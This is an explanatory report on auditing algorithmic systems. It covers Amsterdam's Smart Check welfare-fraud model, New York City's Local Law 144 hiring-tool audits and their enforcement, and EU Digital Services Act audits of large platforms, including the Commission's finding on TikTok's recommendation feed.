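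For Smart Check, Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so people can see what raised a score. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

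The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

Lighthouse compared the first version's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
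| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city adopted the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

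To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse for the other cases. The shares of people wrongly flagged in the two groups became almost equal. But the gap on the last measure in the table grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a difference the city had not examined.

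The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients, did not. The city dropped some inputs, including age, at the council's urging. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and should stop. The city rejected this main advice, though a later project account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), credits the council with "valuable input".

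In a live pilot in 2023, the corrected model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than before and was hardly any better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse gives no margin of error for these gaps, so chance may explain part of them. It attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low, but has no clear explanation for the reversal.

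In November 2023, the alderman responsible for social affairs cancelled the project. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Welfare applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had documented but not corrected. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but still contains the statement that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process.

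Popoola and Sheppard rate directly readable models, such as scorecards, as best able to provide fair explanations. Smart Check was such a model. Its readability helped outsiders examine the system but did not make its effects fair or predictable. The city gave the reporters the code and several versions of the model. It ran their tests on personal data it could not legally share, so the reporters had to trust the results. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

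The researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam partly avoided this problem by first testing its model on old applications, without consequences for the applicants. That test exposed the first model's bias, but the corrected model's good result did not hold for new applications.

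Meanwhile, the city's audit office was examining how Amsterdam managed its algorithms. The city's reply, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, October 2023), reports that the office found the city's rules adequate for 49 of 61 relevant risks. The office advised the city's executive that it should itself make decisions about the fairness of algorithms, and should discuss with the elected council how certain it should be that a system is free of bias.

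### An audit plan

For the hypothetical lender, a joint audit could proceed in this order:

1. **Scope.** Include the model, the letters, the loan officers' decisions and the reviews. List the groups to compare, and add combinations such as women under 25 where there are enough people. Smart Check's gap for parents went unnoticed because nobody had listed them.
2. **Criteria.** Set a separate requirement for each subject and apply it to every group. For example, at least 90 per cent of letters must be accurate among under-25s as well as overall. Consult affected people before fixing the criteria, and record any objection to using the system at all.
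3. **Evidence.** Draw one sample of applications for all the tests, with extra cases from small groups. Link each application to the model version, the letter, the officer's decision and any review. Collect the same figures for the process that the model replaced, if they exist.
4. **Tests.** Check the letters first, because they may reveal inputs that need closer study. Then compare approval rates, errors and the cost of recourse. Repeat the tests on the newest applications, since results from older ones may not hold.
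5. **Conflicts between criteria.** Dropping years in the current job might shorten the wait for young applicants but make the model's predictions worse. The lender's board should decide which matters more and give its reasons in writing, and the auditor should report who loses by the decision. The board can't trade away a legal duty.
6. **Conclusion.** Give a finding on each criterion for each group, with no average. In the example, the lender meets the criterion on approval rates and fails the one on letters to under-25s. Once it has corrected the letters or the model, the auditor should rerun every test, including those it passed.

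## What did New York City's hiring audits show?

In July 2023, New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial software. Under Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021, employers must have their automated hiring tools independently audited every year and publish the results. Nearly all the impact ratios that employers published in the first few months were above 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But few employers published anything, and outsiders can't tell whether the rest broke the law or were exempt from it.

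### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. It covers software based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, but only if the software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules recognise three ways in which a tool can do so:

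- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Employers that use the same vendor's tool can pool their data, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of it. Cen and Alur add that employers can exclude some past data, such as data from particular periods, if they disclose the exclusion. Under the rules, the auditor decides how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

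When a tool gives each candidate a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 250 of each score above the median. The employer can publish a ratio of 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

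Employers must also tell candidates that they use a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. DLA Piper says this notice informs people of a right to "opt out". However, an employer has to offer an alternative only where another law requires one, for example because of a disability (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024), so for most candidates, opting out means not applying.

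The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, job advert or applicant. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. Candidates can't sue under the law.

### What the law leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.50, although it may be breaking other laws. Amendments to Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 instead prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

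An employer could also comply with Local Law 144 without any evidence that a tool predicts job performance. However, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the main question about any screening test under US civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires.

The audits also don't cover explanations. The notice to candidates describes in general terms what the tool assesses, but a rejected candidate has no right under this law to learn why the tool rejected her, and the auditor does not check any reasons she receives.

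Age and disability are missing too. In 2023, the EEOC reached its first settlement in an algorithmic hiring case, with iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected older applicants. An audit limited to race and sex would not have examined how the software treated them.

Because the law sets no condition for the tool to meet, the auditor has little to conclude. The work is closer to an agreed-upon procedures engagement than to an assurance engagement. Some auditors do more, as in the criterion audit described earlier, but the law does not require it.

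### Why a missing audit proves little

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. Wright and colleagues had trained them to search as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, on the company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and obtained two more audit reports by emailing the employers.

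| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Had no openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it shows little about jobs in shops or warehouses. The researchers also included employers whose audits they had already found, which may have raised the share with audits.

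The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice, only some of which would be a breach. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an organisation is breaking a rule or the rule doesn't apply to it.

| Possible explanation | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
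| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but is withholding it | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | No |
| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

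The third explanation is hard to rule out because the law's scope depends on how an employer uses a tool. Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring CVs. The first gives the score a weight of 40 per cent and two interviews 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30 per cent and the interviews 35 per cent each, so it doesn't. The same software scores a candidate who applies to both, but the law protects her only at the first, and she can't find out the weights.

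Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others said they did not rely solely on automated hiring tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers tools whose score outweighs every other factor.

Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Outsiders would then only need to find out whether an employer had such a system. Employers that barely look at the scores would also have to pay for audits, which would be of little value. That drawback seems acceptable, because without a clear scope nobody can work out how many employers comply.

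Later counts also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find as of early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue.

### Why the published results look good

Several of the 18 employers in the Cornell study had posted the same report as their software vendor, which left 13 different reports. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. There are good reasons to doubt that this means most hiring tools in New York select people from different groups at similar rates.

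Employers can choose what to reveal. In a companion study, people who worked in the audit industry told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had impact ratios below 0.8. They also said that several audit firms had clients that paid for a legally required audit and then did not post it. These accounts are recollections, and the interviewers had no set of unpublished audits to check them against. They are consistent with the case of one employer that removed its report from its website before the Cornell study began. Archived copies show ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have removed the report because it stopped using the tool.

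If employers tend to hide bad results, the public record could be misleading. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get good results and 40 get bad ones. If 15 of the 60 and one of the 40 publish, the public audits will show a pass rate of 94 per cent (15 of 16), when the true rate is 60 per cent.

Employers have a reason not to publish bad audit results. The EEOC or a rejected candidate's lawyer could use them as evidence in a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fine. The EEOC has become less of a threat since the study, as the federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. Employers may therefore be less afraid to publish bad results, but those results are also less likely to lead to federal action. Private lawsuits are still possible.

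Across the reports, employers lawfully left out 20 per cent of the impact ratios because the groups were too small, and most of these ratios were for indigenous people. Ratios based on a handful of applicants would be unreliable, but if employers leave them out every year, the smallest groups may never appear in an audit. Pooling can also hide gaps, as it did in the pymetrics data.

The law is also supposed to help candidates decide where to apply, but it seems to have failed. Students often ran out of time without finding anything, after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for the notices and 19 for the audits. None of the reports explained the figures well enough for a candidate to act on them. Even a clear report wouldn't let candidates compare the software with human recruiters, who may be more biased, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for recruiters.

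### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In testimony on a City Council bill, DCWP described its policy as "an education-first approach" and said it had received few complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement system "ineffective" in a report published on 2 December 2025.

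The Comptroller's auditors repeated the department's review of 32 companies whose published audits Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper reports that the department's reviewers had neither followed its formal "Enforcement Workbook" nor consulted the city's technology office.

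The 17 possible violations are unproven, and some companies may account for more than one. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review could not show how often employers that had published nothing were breaking the law.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but the complaint system barely worked. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

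The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It agreed to publish clearer instructions for complaints, train staff, track each case, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It would not commit to studying why complaints were so rare, looking for violations that no one had complained about, or fully investigating the 17 possible violations, though it might review some of them.

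The department replied that it had limited resources and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The first point may well be fair, but the second is weak because an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of them would have little evidence either way.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department can read an employer's website without special powers, but it may need them to find out how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

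### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner after the Comptroller's report. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes his first ten months. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given more money and staff to the department, which now has a research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws.

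These changes could matter more than the promises of December 2025, because the refusal to look for violations without a complaint began before Levine. A larger research staff could check employers' websites every year and ask those with no audit which tools they use. But employers that give a score slightly less weight than an interview would still be exempt.

In May 2026, City Council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the department. According to Hoodline, the office would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement action, but could not impose penalties itself. The bill was then in committee. It would address the misrouted complaints, but candidates who don't know that software rejected them would still not know to complain.

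### What the law has achieved

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that it produced public evidence where almost none existed. Researchers can now read more than a hundred bias audits and criticise their methods.

The law also created a market for auditors. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to automate the required tests. Automation makes audits cheaper, which gives employers less excuse for skipping them, but it also makes it easier to complete an audit without asking whether the tool should be used at all.

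Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change hiring by making employers stop and consider what their tools do. Some evidence supports this. One employer told the researchers it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found others that had avoided the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law.

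None of this shows whether discrimination has fallen. The public audits come from employers that chose to publish, so a rise in the average impact ratio could mean that the tools improved or that employers with bad results stopped publishing. Employers that abandon their tools don't necessarily treat candidates more fairly. If an employer drops software with an impact ratio of 0.75 and goes back to recruiters whose ratio is 0.65, women or minority candidates will be worse off, and the law won't require the employer to measure or publish the new ratio.

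## What did the EU's audits of online platforms show?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers both explanations and social effects, whereas New York's hiring audits cover selection rates but not explanations. The DSA requires the largest online platforms to explain how they recommend content, assess and reduce the harm they may do to society, and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. Platforms published audit reports in late 2024 and late 2025, and have now published many of the 2026 reports. The auditors found that platforms complied with most duties, but seldom tested how a feed behaves. For some of the biggest social networks, they gave no opinion on the main duties to reduce harm.

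### Why the law joins explanations and risks

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These services include TikTok, Facebook, Google Search, Booking.com and Wikipedia. The European Commission enforces the rules and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

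Five articles matter most here:

- **Article 27** requires a platform to describe the "main parameters" of its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees. Users must also be able to find and change any options it offers.
- **Article 38** requires at least one version of the feed that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests.
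- **Article 34** requires a yearly assessment of "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, elections, minors and mental well-being.
- **Article 35** requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
- **Article 37** requires the yearly audit.

As with the lender's letters, an accurate explanation does not prevent harm. Even if a platform accurately says it favours videos similar to those a user has watched to the end, a 15-year-old who finishes videos about extreme dieting will still get more of them. Article 34 therefore also requires the platform to consider how the design of its recommender system affects each risk.

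The auditor must have expertise in algorithms and is entitled to all relevant data. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, and recommends changes unless the opinion is fully positive. The Commission's detailed rules on these audits require sufficient and reliable evidence, as ISAE 3000 does, without specifying how much is enough.

### How auditors tested the explanations

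The DSA does not define several of the terms an auditor needs for Article 27. Platforms supplied their own definitions, which Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compared:

| Words in the law | Pinterest | Snapchat | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plain and intelligible language" | No acronyms or technical terms | Straightforward vocabulary that is easy to understand | Suitable for a general audience with varying technical skills |
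| "Main parameters" | The most significant factors in a recommendation | The primary factors that determine the output | Broad categories of signals |
| "Directly and easily accessible" | A pop-up at first, then one click away | Available to all users | Blacked out in the published report |

A vague phrase such as "your activity" might be enough under TikTok's definition of main parameters, but an auditor using Pinterest's definition could ask which activity matters most.

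Auditors rarely challenged the platforms' own definitions. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the accountancy firm EY had copied the text of the law into its Facebook report as the "audit criteria" and added Facebook's own definitions where it had any. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel objects that an auditor who works this way checks whether the platform follows its own reading of the law, rather than the law itself. The reports did make some of these readings public, so outsiders can now criticise them. For example, Facebook takes "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours.

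Solarova and colleagues compared how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled the same duties. EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed works (Article 27) | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about the whole audit period |
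| Show minors no ads that use profiling (Article 28) | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, so left age checks unexamined |
| Allow no ad targeting by sensitive data, such as health (Article 26) | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted who was responsible by contract for the data in a campaign | Checked that the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords |

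EY examined outputs at YouTube but only the interface at Facebook, so the choice of auditor does not explain these differences. Chapman considers the YouTube test the most robust of those he reviewed. Solarova and colleagues note that EY did not report how much the settings affected the feed. A setting that changed two of the next hundred videos would have influenced the feed, but few users would say it gave them control over what they saw.

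In its check of Facebook's interface, EY also failed to mention a known problem. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook did not keep a user's choice of a feed without profiling. An auditor could have tested this by turning profiling off and returning to the app later.

For YouTube, EY also compared the published list of main parameters with the recommender system's code and documentation, and found that they matched. This is a better check than reading the explanation alone, since researchers had already shown that TikTok gave users false reasons for its recommendations. However, a parameter can appear in the code and have almost no effect on what people see, so the auditor would also have to test how much each one influences the recommendations.

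EY set a broader limit in its YouTube report, declining to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", partly because algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. KPMG made a similar statement about TikTok, as did Deloitte about LinkedIn. Holznagel replies that such problems are reasons to test an algorithm. A positive opinion on Article 27 should therefore be read as an opinion on the platform's description and settings, not as evidence that the auditor established how the feed behaves.

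Auditors checked even simple duties in different ways. Article 26 also requires platforms to let influencers label posts that someone has paid for. Annabell, in *DSA Audits*, compared eight first-cycle audits of this duty and found that questioning the platform's staff was the only procedure all eight shared. Five auditors checked whether other users could see the label. Only Deloitte stated a sample size, and its sample at LinkedIn was a single video. All eight platforms passed, including X, which had no label and expected influencers to type hashtags such as #ad.

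These comparisons are limited because Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. They still found that TikTok's auditor admitted gaps in the evidence and reached less favourable conclusions, while platforms with comparable gaps received positive opinions. Four reports can't establish a general rule, but if clients prefer good results, auditors have little reason to be candid about what they could not test.

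### How auditors tested the risks to society

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first cycle. Albert reviewed all 19 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that the auditors mostly checked procedure. They looked at whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and matched each risk with a countermeasure, and whether its paperwork broadly followed the law.

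At YouTube, for instance, EY inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons given for each risk's probability and severity ratings. Holznagel found no sign that EY had questioned the criteria or assessed the risks itself. Under this approach, a platform that rated the danger to teenagers as low could pass if it had followed its own scoring rules and recorded a reason.

Platforms must assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a "critical impact" before they launch it. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. In these recommendations, none of the auditors named a feature that should have been assessed, because they would first have had to decide what counts as critical.

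The auditors' caution is understandable, because no agreed benchmark specifies how much harm to mental health or elections is too much, and an accountancy firm is poorly placed to set one. But an auditor can test whether a safeguard works without deciding how much harm is acceptable. If a platform claims that a button reduces videos about self-harm, the auditor can press it and count the videos. The Commission's rules also require auditors to analyse whether countermeasures are effective, although most of the detailed provisions concern the platform's process. Practical tests were used under an earlier German law on illegal content, when evaluators sent platforms many complaints and observed how the platforms responded.

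FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on the risk duties in the first cycle. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have assessed the risks from data separately but could not produce the assessment. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI expected it to consider the harm from the remaining posts too. Most of FTI's objections were about gaps in X's assessment, so even this audit did not measure how much harm users suffered.

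### The opinions that auditors withheld

In the first cycle, auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok met the main duties in Articles 34 and 35. The Commission was investigating all four for possible breaches of those duties. EY withheld its opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations in total, including those on protecting minors and manipulative design.

EY's reason was that the Commission might have "potentially significant contrary evidence", so EY could not be sure its own evidence was sufficient. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong, had advised auditors not to give a conclusion in many such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal claims if the Commission later contradicts them.

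Holznagel argues that the law does not permit these gaps. Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance and contains no exception for duties under investigation. He considers three possible defences:

- **Confidentiality** would allow the platform to black out parts of the published report, but not to leave the audit undone.
- **Lack of cooperation** by the platform might excuse an auditor, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully.
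- **The right not to incriminate oneself** is very limited for companies, and the auditors did not invoke it.

ISAE 3000 lets auditors decline to give a conclusion when they lack evidence, but EY did not report that anything was missing from Facebook's own records. EY's reason was that someone else might know more, which is possible in almost any audit. An auditor could instead report what it found and state that it had not seen the Commission's evidence. This was possible in practice, since FTI gave opinions on X's risk duties while the Commission was investigating them.

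The gaps are also in areas where an independent check would be most useful. The Commission's rules require auditors to test algorithms when they have reasonable doubts about compliance, and outside evidence can raise such doubts. Holznagel considers an open investigation to be evidence of this kind. If so, an investigation should lead an auditor to do more tests, yet these auditors gave no opinion.

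### The 2024, 2025 and 2026 cycles

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions in the first two audit cycles. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, so it is not neutral, but the underlying reports are public.

| Opinions on individual obligations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

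These shares exclude withheld opinions, so they can improve when an auditor stops giving an opinion. Suppose auditors give 80 positive and 20 negative opinions one year. If they withhold ten of the negative ones the next year and nothing else changes, the positive share rises from 80 to 89 per cent. Something like this happened at X, where a new auditor gave no conclusion on duties under investigation, including those that FTI had found X to be breaching. Four platforms also had their first audit in 2025, so the two columns do not cover the same companies.

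The 2025 results for the duties to explain and the duties on risk were quite different:

| Duty, 2025 | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the main parameters, Article 27(1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed without profiling, Article 38 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

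In 2024, between 13 and 25 per cent of the opinions on recommender systems were negative. In 2025 none were, although KPMG reports that many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight different factors. Article 27 requires platforms to give the reasons for the factors' relative importance, so some auditors seem to have commented on gaps in the explanation instead of giving a negative opinion.

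Auditors were much stricter about a duty they could check against records. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell that person what it decided and how to contest the decision. In 2025, 43 per cent of opinions on this duty were negative, up from 15 per cent. Auditors can easily prove that a notice was missing or late, but to fault the explanation of a feed they must judge what would have been good enough.

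Nineteen of the 23 platforms and search engines in the 2025 analysis received a negative overall opinion, although only 6 per cent of the opinions on individual obligations were negative. The overall opinions are hard to compare. X received a negative one because of the number of open investigations, despite having no negative opinion on any single obligation. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

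Some reports from the 2026 cycle were still unpublished on 1 December, so it is too early for a similar count. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Those guidelines treat self-declared age as insufficient and call for age verification for high-risk content. An auditor who accepted users' stated ages, as EY did at Facebook in 2024, would now have to explain why.

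The pornography site Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. The audit reached a clear judgement on a social risk, but the previous year's finding had not changed Pornhub's policy.

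Platforms described generative AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 risk assessments and covered it as a routine subject in 2026. Google added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly described them as coming from elsewhere. The Commission, however, is investigating images made by X's chatbot, Grok. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. An auditor can't tell whether the labelling works without an estimate of how many AI-generated videos TikTok failed to label.

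### What the Commission found in TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached its duties to assess and reduce risk. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of video, the more TikTok's "For You" feed recommends similar ones. This "rabbit hole", as officials call it, can damage mental health when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image.

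TikTok had already acknowledged in its 2025 risk assessment that repeated exposure to similar videos can harm people even if each video follows the rules, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). TikTok assessed this risk as part of a broad category that also included dangerous challenges and excessive use, and it combined minors with adults. It rated the whole category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

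TikTok's evidence for the lower rating did not show whether its main safeguard worked. That safeguard, "dispersion", spaces out similar videos that TikTok's rules allow. To support the medium rating, TikTok cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those counts don't measure how often a user gets a fifth permitted video on the same sad theme. TikTok also did not disclose how much repetition it allows. An auditor who checked only that the risk had a score, a reason and a countermeasure could have passed this assessment.

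Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that Commission investigators examined the effects of TikTok's feed. They obtained internal documents and worked with psychologists, psychiatrists and system design experts to analyse about 20,000 videos, chosen because they broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. The investigators concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while, which a one-day test could easily miss.

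KPMG had given no opinion on these duties in the first cycle because of the investigation, so the Commission did not overturn an auditor's opinion here. The case is better evidence of what a determined investigator can find than of an auditor's mistake. It also weakens the excuse that recommender systems are too complex to assess, since an official said the team did not need the exact algorithm. But the Commission spent two and a half years building its methods, far longer than a yearly audit allows. It keeps the methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. TikTok can still challenge the evidence before any final decision.

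### Tests with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors test platforms' behaviour with automated accounts. The auditor gives each account an age, location and interests, has it watch and search for videos over days or weeks, and records what the platform shows it. An auditor could run the same script on several platforms and repeat it the next year. The researchers would use this alongside ordinary audit work, because automated accounts can't be used to check whether a company has an independent compliance officer.

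Solarova and colleagues describe, for example, a test of the ban on using profiling to target ads at minors. It uses two sets of accounts, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, such as gaming and beauty. Each account spends up to an hour a day on the platform for 20 days. The auditor then counts the ads that match each account's interests. If the share of matching ads is not significantly lower for minors than for adults, the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

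That rule could wrongly fail a platform or wrongly pass one. A test with too few accounts may find no significant difference between adults and minors even if the platform never profiles minors. And if 40 per cent of the adults' ads and 20 per cent of the minors' ads match their interests, the platform would pass, although it might only be profiling minors less than adults, which the law also bans.

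A comparison among minors would fit the ban better. The auditor could give half the accounts a history of gaming videos and the other half a history of beauty videos, then show both halves the same new videos and count the ads for games. If the gaming accounts receive clearly more of these ads, the platform is using their history. The new videos need to be the same because a platform may show a game ad beside a gaming video based on the video rather than the viewer.

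Other limits are harder to remove. Auditors need separate software for each platform, and scripted accounts do not behave like real teenagers. Researchers also choose the scripts largely by intuition, so they may miss the behaviour that leads to harm. Platforms change so often that earlier audits have proved hard to reproduce. Auditors could replace scripted accounts with feeds supplied by real people, but they would then lose control over what those people watch.

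A small test may also miss what happens to a minority of users. According to an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, TikTok had withheld measures against repeated exposure from a control group of about 10 per cent of users. If TikTok assigned simulated accounts to such a group at the same rate, a test with ten accounts would have a 35 per cent chance of missing the group. The auditor would need 29 accounts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member. An auditor with access to internal data under Article 37 could ask for the list of experiments, then place test accounts in each group.

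Finally, auditors can use simulated users to measure what a platform shows people, but not whether it harms them. To judge whether 30 videos about loneliness in an hour are dangerous, an auditor needs evidence of how such videos affect real people, which the Commission's psychologists and psychiatrists were there to provide.

### ChatGPT comes under the audit rules

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In the first cycle, the audits came out about 15 months after the duties began. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in 2028.

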